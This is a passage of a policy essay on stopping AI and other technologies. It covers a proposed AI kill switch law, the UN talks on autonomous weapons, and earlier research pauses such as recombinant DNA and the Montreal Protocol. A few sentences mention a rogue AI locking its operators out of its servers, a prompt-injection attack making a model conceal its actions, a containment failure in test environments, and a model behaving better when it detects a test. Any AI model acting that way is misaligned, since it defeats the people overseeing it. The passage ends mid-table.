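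The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the argument that systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. This is hard to dispute for a system that attacks from abroad, because a British minister can't order a data centre in Texas to shut down. It is a weaker reason for having no switch at all. British hospitals and banks also run on American models, and Parliament could require any company that sells to them to be able to cut off its British service without waiting for the US government. The power to order a shutdown also depends on where developers are based, so California could give orders to companies that most governments can only ask for help.

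### Who decides, and on what grounds

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, found it "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The federal bill gives the decision to the Secretary, but this does not resolve the concern, because the two officials the Secretary must consult serve the same president and neither can veto an order.

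A government could misuse the power against a company it dislikes, a company whose model gives answers it dislikes, or a company's users. The Act requires companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the service's own terms. After an incident, an order may include such suspensions. A Secretary could try to use a real incident as an excuse to cut off a troublesome newspaper, but the order would be proportionate only if the newspaper had some connection to the incident.

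Congress had a similar argument in 2010, when three senators proposed emergency powers over critical computer networks and critics called the bill an "internet kill switch". In January 2011, Egypt's government shut down most of the country's internet during mass protests. The senators soon offered a new version that expressly denied the president any authority to shut down the internet, but neither version passed. The AI Kill Switch Act has no comparable list of forbidden purposes, and its sponsors could add one without giving up much.

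Supporters can reply that the government already has a kill switch, with fewer rules than the Act would impose. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic relied on export law. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarised the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. The Act would at least require a stated incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a chance to go to court. This is a good argument for passing a law of this kind. The Act would be better if it also stopped officials from using export controls for the same purpose, because as written it would let them choose whichever power has fewer conditions.

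Court review protects companies less than it seems to. A model might be offline for weeks before the appeals court ruled, although the court could probably suspend the order in the meantime. Under the Act, only the developer can challenge the order, so a hospital that lost its software would have to hope that the developer did so, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill might prefer not to.

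The order also has no end date, and the Act sets no condition for lifting it. The temporary restraining order used in American courts is a useful model. A federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer period. A similar limit on shutdown orders would let the Secretary act within minutes and then require the government to show a judge its evidence. It would also meet the European Commission's review test, which matters most when officials acted on very little evidence.

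### Hospitals and other dependent services

Stopping a model also stops whatever runs on it. If a hospital uses one to write up doctors' notes, the doctors can type the notes themselves for a day, but if it uses the model to decide which brain scans a specialist should read first, a sudden shutdown could delay treatment for a stroke. The safe state for such a service is a simpler mode, like a pacemaker's backup rhythm. The Act's provision for moving work to an earlier version of the model would serve that purpose.

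But that provision, like the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, is among the matters the Secretary must consider when writing rules. The text's only test for an emergency order is whether it is proportionate to the incident. The Secretary has no express duty to consider the harm the shutdown itself would cause, and so might overlook it. A court might read such a duty into the word "proportionate", but Congress could state it explicitly.

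Milder measures make that decision easier. Suppose a full shutdown would cost an AI system's customers $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if the system is dangerous. Slowing the system would cost them $50 million and prevent half the damage. If *p* is the chance that the system is dangerous, the expected net benefit in billions of dollars is 20*p* − 1 for the shutdown and 10*p* − 0.05 for the slowdown.

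| Chance that the system is dangerous | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Do nothing |
| 0.5% to 9.5% | Slow it down |
| Above 9.5% | Shut it down |

If officials could only shut the system down fully or do nothing, they should shut it down at any chance above 5%. The option of slowing it lets them act on weaker evidence and still avoid some unnecessary shutdowns. This benefit disappears if slowing the system achieves nothing, as when it has already copied itself elsewhere. The Act also reduces the benefit, because it requires officials to find that an incident has occurred before they can order even a slowdown, just as for a full shutdown.

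Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the Act, argued that control would speed up adoption: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." A hospital may well be more willing to buy a system that somebody can stop. It will be less willing if an official in another city can stop the system without notice, so it would want the fallback written into the purchase contract.

### Attackers and the switch

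The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argued that compulsory kill switches would endanger the critical infrastructure they are meant to protect. The Clipper chip was a 1993 American encryption device that would have let police decrypt communications using keys held by government agencies. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how to get around its safeguards, and the plan collapsed.

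The comparison fits remote switches built into chips better than it fits this bill. Under the Act, the government would order a company to shut down its system, and the company's staff would do so with controls the company needs anyway. The government would have no key and could not send the shutdown signal itself. The controls would still attract attackers, because anyone who stole them could turn off every product that depends on the model. Banks reduce a similar risk by requiring two people to approve a large transfer. A developer could require the same for a full shutdown while letting any one engineer suspend a single account.

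An attacker could get a system shut down without stealing anything. A forged order that arrived on a Friday evening and threatened a penalty of $20 million a day could frighten a company into shutting itself down, so the department would need a way to prove that its orders were real. An attacker could also deliberately cause a covered incident by feeding a model hidden instructions to conceal what it is doing. The right response would then be to block the attacker's account and leave the hospitals connected, but officials would have to work out quickly that someone had tricked the model.

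The opposite danger is that the company can no longer shut its system down. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. An order to that company would achieve nothing. Data centre staff could still cut the power from inside the building, but the Act gives the Secretary no authority over a data centre that only rents out its machines. SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to keep their own shutdown switch.

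## The attempt to ban autonomous weapons that cannot be controlled

The AI Kill Switch Act and similar bills depend on a shutdown order reaching the machine. In a war, the enemy will try to block that order. Since 2014, governments have been discussing how people can control a weapon under those conditions. These talks are the longest-running effort to ban a class of robots because people cannot control them.

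The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. They began as informal meetings. In 2016 the member states decided to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Ten years later the group has agreed on a definition and draft rules, but there is no treaty.

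### What makes a weapon autonomous

The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the GGE on LAWS, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A pilot who watches a drone's video feed and picks out a truck to attack is using a remote-controlled weapon. If the pilot tells the same drone to find trucks and attack them, the drone is an autonomous weapon, even though the pilot chose the kind of target.

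In September 2026 the group decided to define autonomous weapons by what they can do. According to a United Nations transcript of its last day, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said members had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. He also distinguished between a particular formation that officers have chosen and a category, such as all tanks, within which the weapon chooses. A weapon that chooses within a category counts as autonomous, while one sent against a formation chosen by officers apparently does not.

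Such a broad definition includes weapons that hardly anyone wants to ban. Since 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without help from sailors, who would react too slowly. Banning all autonomous weapons would remove that defence. Most proposals would therefore ban the weapons that people cannot control and would regulate the rest.

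### The Red Cross position and the draft text

The best-known version of the two-part approach comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war. In May 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any that target people. Under its proposal, armies could use other autonomous weapons within limits. The table compares that position with the group's draft of December 2025.

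| | ICRC, 2021 | Draft text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Prohibit them | Prohibit their use if the user cannot anticipate and limit their effects "as required by" the law of war |
| Weapons that target people | Prohibit them | No general prohibition |
| Permitted targets | Objects that are military by nature, such as tanks | "Military objects" |
| Place | Where there are no civilians, for example | A defined perimeter |
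| Time and scale | Limit both, so that a person can judge each attack | Limit both, including the number of attacks |
| Stopping the weapon | People must be able to supervise it and deactivate it in time | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, or both |

The draft's ban on unpredictable weapons is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, because the user must be able to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. But the user would not have to convince anyone outside their own government. The words "as required by" the law of war also tie the ban to existing duties, so it may not ban anything that is lawful today.

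The ICRC's main worry about the later drafts is that a weapon could strike a target that is no longer lawful. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls the July 2026 version a sufficient basis for negotiations but objects to the removal of the restriction to targets that are military by nature. A tank remains a military target, but the paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily. The bus is a lawful target only during the military trip, and a weapon could strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

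People are even harder for a machine to classify than buses, because a soldier becomes an unlawful target on surrendering or collapsing from a wound, and the machine would have to recognise this from posture and movement. The ICRC could hardly imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. It therefore asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence or approach can trigger. This argument applies even to predictable weapons, since a machine that reliably shoots anyone carrying a rifle would shoot some soldiers who are surrendering.

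### The precedent of blinding lasers

Campaigners for a treaty often point out that the CCW has banned a weapon before armies used it widely. In October 1995 its members adopted a protocol banning laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already advertising such a weapon, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes. The Pentagon cancelled the American project that month. The protocol took effect in 1998, and no army is known to have added blinding lasers to its regular arsenal.

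The protocol is narrow. It bans states from using or transferring blinding laser weapons but not from building or keeping them, and it has no inspectors. It exempts blindness caused incidentally by a lawful use of lasers, such as an attack on a tank's sights. It counts blindness as permanent only if the loss of sight is irreversible and leaves vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes.

Each of those features is hard to reproduce for autonomous weapons. Negotiators could define a blinding laser by its purpose because it was a distinct device that did one thing. The Geneva group rejected that kind of definition in September, with good reason, since a manufacturer could say it had designed its drone for surveillance. But a definition based on capability covers everything from ship defences to any armed drone with the right software.

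The injury from a blinding laser was also easy to recognise. An eye doctor can tell that a laser burned a soldier's retina, but a crater looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Public horror at deliberate blinding helped the campaign too. The idea of being killed by an algorithm may horrify people in a similar way, but only if they find out that an algorithm was responsible.

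The biggest difference is how much military capability a ban would take away. Armies that gave up blinding lasers kept their laser rangefinders, their guided bombs and every other means of disabling the same soldier. They would lose much more by giving up autonomy. In Ukraine, where both sides jam each other's drones, manufacturers have added software that keeps a drone on its chosen target after the radio fails. A commander who has lost half a day's drones to jamming will want more of that software. The laser ban therefore shows that states can ban a weapon early when they expect to lose little by it, but it is weak evidence that they would ban a weapon they badly want.

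### The votes in New York and the talks in Geneva

Most governments want rules for autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons in 2023 with 152 votes in favour, and 166 states voted for the second in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The third, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against it, although the United States had voted for the first two. Support was about the same in autumn 2026, at 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

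These votes are not binding. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* explained after the committee vote that the 2025 resolution called on the CCW to complete its draft rules "with a view to future negotiations". The majority thus sent the question back to a body that decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block an agreement.

The expert group finished its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft rules, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), up from 42 a year earlier. But Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations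 Growing* (2026) also describes the final text as weaker than the discussions, though good enough to start negotiations.

The decision fell to the CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the result he describes matches other reports.

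| When | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain |
| Saturday, about 2:00 am | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
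| Saturday, 3:30 am | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding.

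The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" in the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. The new mandate is some progress because it is to write the instrument itself, while the old one was to formulate "elements of an instrument". But the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by 2026, and Russia or the United States can still veto a binding one in 2028.

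The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, without the objectors. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests how many might take part, though Jurist noted that the count includes states merely open to negotiating. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions this way, but neither the United States nor Russia joined them. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, probably sooner, because installing software is faster than laying a minefield.

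### The case against a ban

Opponents of a ban argue first that it could kill civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long maintained that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself and does not take revenge for a dead friend. The realistic alternative to an autonomous munition is also often an artillery barrage rather than a careful soldier with a rifle. A munition that can tell a tank from a bus might spare passengers whom a shell would kill. If so, banning it would be a false alarm, and those passengers would die as a result. Russia made a version of this argument in September. The transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records its view that autonomous weapons have big advantages for limiting harm in war.

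This is a good argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but a weaker one against the two-part approach. Armies could keep a munition that reliably distinguishes tanks from buses, because its choice of targets is predictable. Total civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes, not just the accuracy of each one. If autonomy halves civilian deaths per strike but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by 50%. Nobody can say with confidence which effect would be larger, because armies seldom publish how their weapons chose a target.

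Russia also maintained that existing law is enough. The law of war already requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. A commander who launches a weapon without being able to limit its effects as the law requires is making an indiscriminate attack, whatever technology the weapon uses. On this view, a new treaty would only stigmatize useful equipment. Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

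States disagree about what existing law requires, so accepting the prohibition could still constrain Russia. On the group's last day, Turkey put on record that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty containing many of the detailed rules on attacks, and would therefore read each "must" in the report as referring only to duties it already had. The United States has not joined that treaty either. Turkey added that "control" sets no new legal standard and need not be constant or direct. These positions show why Austria wants a common text instead of a "myriad of national approaches".

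The third objection is that nobody could verify compliance. Two drones may be identical except that one waits for an operator's approval before it attacks, and a technician may be able to change that setting in minutes. Inspectors would have to read the software and then make sure nobody altered it after they left. Turkey has already insisted that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. An army that obeyed the ban could lose to one that cheated, and might never be able to prove the cheating.

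The protocol on blinding laser weapons has held without inspections, but it gives defenders of a treaty on autonomous weapons only modest support, because few armies were tempted to break it. The defenders would make a stronger case by conceding that a rule against autonomy as such is nearly impossible to verify, and by asking which narrower rules a tester could check.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States already has such rules for its own forces. The central requirement of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control. A person can exercise it by deciding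 to launch a weapon whose behaviour they understand.

The directive requires testers to check that a weapon completes its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from an operator. People must also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The armed services need approval from senior officials before developing most new autonomous weapons, and again before fielding them. Some systems that defend ships and bases under an operator's supervision are exempt.

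Supporters of this approach say that it provides most of the safety of a treaty without waiting for Russia to agree. It has survived changes of government, and its tests concern engineering rather than diplomatic wording. Critics reply that a department can rewrite or waive its own policy at any time, and the directive lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. It also places no duty on any other country. Still, its rule on time and area is more concrete than the December 2025 draft's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and negotiators could reasonably borrow it.

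### A loitering munition that loses its radio link

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target and then flies into it. Suppose an operator sends one to look for tanks in a square five kilometres on a side. It flies at 100 kilometres an hour and has 40 minutes of battery left when a jammer cuts its radio link. From then on, nobody can correct or stop it, and what it does depends on what its designers and operator decided beforehand. Of the three senses of "uncontrollable", only predictability then still separates a lawful weapon from a prohibited one.

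| After the link fails, the munition | What a person has decided | What the enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks off and disarms | That there will be no attack | Jamming defeats every munition |
| Attacks only a tank the operator had already picked | The individual target | Jamming defeats munitions still searching |
| Attacks any tank in the square for ten more minutes | The kind of target, the area and the time | Little |
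| Searches anywhere until the battery runs out | The kind of target | Nothing |

A ban should clearly cover the last option. In 40 minutes the munition could fly 67 kilometres in any direction, so its possible victims are spread over some 14,000 square kilometres instead of 25. The operator cannot know who is in that area and so cannot anticipate the effects of the attack.

Breaking off the attack when the control link is lost is the safest choice. It follows the same principle as a factory robot's emergency stop, where a severed cable halts the arm. Nobody in a factory gains by cutting the cable, but an enemy could use a jammer to stop every munition within range, so armies are unlikely to accept the rule in general.

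The dispute is therefore about the third row, where the munition keeps choosing targets within limits. Turkey's reading of "control" would allow this, and so would the Pentagon's directive as long as the munition stays within the intended time and area. The December 2025 draft seems to allow it too, because a self-deactivation mechanism can replace an operator's command. The ICRC would probably add that the target must be military by nature and that no civilians should be nearby.

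The remaining risk depends heavily on the time limit. Suppose civilians enter the square at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that some arrive is about 8% in the ten minutes after the link fails and 28% over the full 40 minutes. An operator who saw an empty road just before the jamming started could reasonably rely on that for a few minutes, but not for the rest of the flight.

For a ban to be enforceable, "control" has to mean that a person set limits on the target, area and time before launch, and that the munition keeps to them without outside help. Keeping to the area is difficult because jammers often block satellite navigation as well as radio, so the munition may not detect that it has left. It can estimate its position from its own motion or from the ground below, but the error may grow over time. A sound rule would require the munition to disarm once it can no longer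 determine whether it is inside the limits.

Testers can check all of this without reading source code. They can jam the munition a hundred times on a range, block its satellite signal, and count how often it disarms on time. A successful test shows only how that version of the software behaved that day, and a government could still install different software before a war.

Investigators would also need evidence after a strike. The operator's ground station could record the munition's square, its time limit and the moment the link failed, and this record would survive the explosion. If the munition hit a bus 30 kilometres outside its square, investigators could tell from the record whether the limits had failed or nobody had set any. The December 2025 draft leaves investigations to each state's own "internal mechanisms", so the government that launched the munition would also examine the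 record.

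## How bans and pauses on other technologies turned out

Negotiators have not agreed to ban autonomous weapons, so nobody can say how well a ban would work. But scientists and governments have halted work on other technologies, in one case more than 50 years ago. Useful questions about each halt are what people feared, how much they knew, what they stopped, who enforced the halt, what would end it, and how it turned out.

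### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into another. They usually put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose strains live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories had almost no data and admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

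In their letter, they asked scientists to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or until there were ways to stop the new molecules from spreading, and called for an international meeting early the next year to review the matter. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

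Some 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed, though not unanimously, to replace the pause with containment matched to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating and smoking, while the highest required airlocks, showers and filtered air. Riskier experiments also needed weakened bacteria. Under guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976, one grade of these bacteria had to be so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The scientists continued to defer a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes.

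Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA research, including one for a total moratorium, and passed none. Johnson (1982) explained in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that the guidelines bound only federally funded researchers, although most companies followed them voluntarily. In the foreword to a memoir of the controversy by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters suggested that guidelines were enough because the government paid for most of the research, so a scientist who ignored them could lose his grants. Martin Cline of the University of California lost grants after he tried recombinant DNA on two patients in 1980 without permission.

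The feared epidemic never came. NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH eased its rules from January 1979. In July 1981 it exempted work with the standard laboratory strain, which about 80% of studies used, from the rules.

The pause was therefore largely a false alarm, but it delayed research only a little. Walters thought that Asilomar and the guidelines had set the field back by two or three years at most, and he blamed part of that delay on the 1976 guidelines, which had no clear procedure for revision. Fredrickson had a more basic complaint, that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks" by restricting the experiments that could reveal them.

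The Asilomar approach suits robots well. A company can test a humanoid behind a fence, then in a few homes with staff present, and remove the precautions as the evidence comes in. The approach is less suited to frontier models because they are harder to contain than the weakened bacteria used in laboratories, which die if they escape. A stolen copy of a model works just as well on someone else's computers, and containment failed in OpenAI's isolated test environments in July 2026. A capable model might also behave better when it detects a test, which bacteria don't do.

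### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union approved no genetically modified (GM) crops after April 1998, according to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999). Opponents feared for wildlife and human health. In 1999 The Independent reported that the European Commission had put new applications on hold after research suggested that GM crops might endanger a butterfly. But the Union's scientific advisers had judged several of the waiting crops safe.

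EU environment ministers rejected a formal moratorium on new GM approvals in June 1999, after Britain objected that it would be illegal. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals anyway, and together they had enough votes to do so. Europaudvalget's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a Danish parliamentary paper, contains two declarations from that meeting, which set different conditions for resuming approvals. The five blocking states wanted rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Seven others, including Germany and Spain, intended to approve nothing until someone demonstrated "no adverse effect on the environment and human health".

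Legislators met the first condition by passing a law in 2003, and approvals resumed the next year. The second condition is the strong form of the precautionary principle, and no experiment could fully satisfy it. Neither condition had much to do with the butterfly. Field studies published in 2001 found that the most common GM maize posed a negligible risk to it, but the halt continued because the labelling rules were not ready.

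The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its panel found that Europe had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, although European officials denied there was one. According to a WTO summary (2006), the moratorium broke trade rules because it caused "undue delays", as did the handling of 24 of the 27 individual products in dispute. The panel treated the moratorium as a procedural matter, so it did not need to decide whether the crops were safe.

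The WTO panel's reasoning on scientific evidence concerned bans that individual countries had placed on products the European Union had already approved. WTO rules allow a provisional restriction if there is too little evidence to assess the risk. Ecolomics International's *EC-Biotech Analyses* explains that the panel found enough evidence for an assessment and therefore rejected this precautionary defence. Under that reasoning, a government that doubts an official finding of safety needs a proper risk assessment of its own to justify a ban. That makes precaution harder to invoke than it was under the European Commission's Communication, which accepted scientific disagreement as a possible reason for it.

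The ruling changed little on European farms. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban GM cultivation without showing any risk, and 17 used that power within months. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize.

A European ban on NEO would come under the WTO agreement on technical regulations, because the agreement in the GM case covers only food safety, pests and diseases. The judges would have to decide whether the ban restricted trade more than necessary, so they would probably consider milder measures, such as a limit on the robot's strength. A frontier model that customers use over the internet is more like a service, so neither agreement fits it well.

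### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while researchers were still flying instruments into the hole to find its cause.

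*How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) describes the CFC phase-out as starting "long before the science was certain". But the diplomats had a plausible chemical mechanism and years of measurements, which was more evidence than Berg's group had. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, told Congress in 1987 that the science was not yet conclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The American negotiator Benedick (2005) recalled that the Senate still ratified the treaty unanimously.

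The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs in about ten years and gave developing countries ten years longer. It set no condition for ending the limits, but its members had to review them at least every four years from 1990, with advice from expert panels. Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a majority vote that binds even the countries that voted against it. In 1990 they decided to end CFC production by 2000, and two years later they moved the date up to 1996. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have no procedure for tightening limits by a binding majority vote.

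Substitutes made these decisions easier. DuPont had a quarter of the world market in CFCs in the late 1970s. It identified its main replacement, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. In early March 1988, its chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after new evidence of ozone loss had appeared, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. It also had less to lose by accepting that evidence because it had a replacement to sell.

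The substitute caused another problem, because HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, the treaty's members agreed to phase those down too. They could do this because the negotiators had designed the treaty to be amended, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* points out.

The danger to the ozone layer was real, and the Montreal Protocol worked. Its scientific panel projected in 2022 that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

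Anyone with the right instruments can check compliance with the ban on CFCs by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. An inspector can check a household robot by buying one and testing it, but air sampling cannot detect an illegally trained frontier model. A large data centre is easy to find, but nobody can tell from outside what it is training. Ozone loss was also gradual, which gave governments time to correct a treaty that was too weak at first.

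### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a virus, for example so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. Scientists do it to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and critics feared that such a virus might escape and start a pandemic. Estimates of that risk differed by many orders of magnitude. In 2014 U.S. federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and discovered forgotten vials of smallpox, which made an escape seem more plausible.

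That October the Obama administration paused new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took more than three years. In the meantime the NIH exempted 10 of the 21 projects it had stopped. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the first Trump administration introduced case-by-case reviews.

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. He also suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research "until a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy" was in place, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). Officials missed the deadline, as Reason (2025) reported, and released the policy on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

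The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven dangerous outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Federal agencies may not fund research that has a substantial risk of producing one of them and could seriously harm society. An independent panel must first review research that might meet both conditions. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the panel exists and the agencies have issued their own guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027.

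Privately funded laboratories are largely outside the policy. According to the policy itself, stopping them would take further legislation. Purely computational research is also allowed, even the design of new microbes, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that officials will monitor how AI affects such work.

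Earlier rules on high-risk life science research relied on a list of pathogens, whereas the new policy looks at the possible consequences of the research, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026). A list is easy to apply but misses organisms nobody has thought of. A test based on consequences can cover them, but scientists may not know in advance whether it forbids their experiment. Legislators have the same choice with frontier AI models, between a threshold for training compute, which works like the list, and a ban on dangerous abilities, which works like the newer test.

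Twelve years after the first pause, nobody knows whether it prevented an accident. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, so we cannot use the pandemic to judge whether fears of a laboratory accident were justified.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed molecules and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Nobody has made one. Immune systems and natural predators recognise microbes largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium from spreading.

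In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about the danger of mirror bacteria, and several researchers who had been trying to create them have given up, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A German expert committee examined the scientists' analysis the next year and supported its main findings. *Biological risk from the mirror world* explains that the 38 recommended against creating mirror bacteria at any level of containment and wanted funders to refuse to pay for it. They were open to reconsidering if compelling evidence showed that mirror life would be safe. On the current path the technology is decades away, though AI could shorten that.

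Support for restraint has grown since then:

- A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on mirror cells, and two American funders said they would not pay for mirror organisms (ECOticias reported both decisions).
- An American and a Chinese non-governmental organisation jointly declared that nobody should ever create mirror life, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026).
- The British government committed itself to work on identifying and reducing the risks.

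The firmest measure may be a footnote in the July 2026 US policy, which classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. This bars federal funding for the work but does not make it illegal.

The scientists behind the warning believe that nobody is trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. They still disagree about the steps toward making them. Single mirror molecules pose little risk, and medicines made from them could last longer because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down. A mirror ribosome, the cell's machine for building proteins, would make such molecules more cheaply but would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. Some scientists regard building one as a red line, according to the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

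People who want to ban superintelligence can fairly cite this case, because researchers gave up a goal before anyone had proved it harmful. But they gave up much less than AI companies would. No company sells mirror bacteria, so a halt takes no product away from customers. The "precursor" clause in the Sanders bill is meant to set a limit similar to the one at mirror ribosomes, but it would affect models that millions of people already use.

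### What the five cases have in common

The table compares the cases on four features that might explain why some halts worked better than others.

| Case | People who had to comply | Boundary | Substitute | Exit condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Few laboratories, mostly on federal grants | Two kinds of experiment | Weakened bacteria | Better evidence or containment | General pause over in seven months; danger small |
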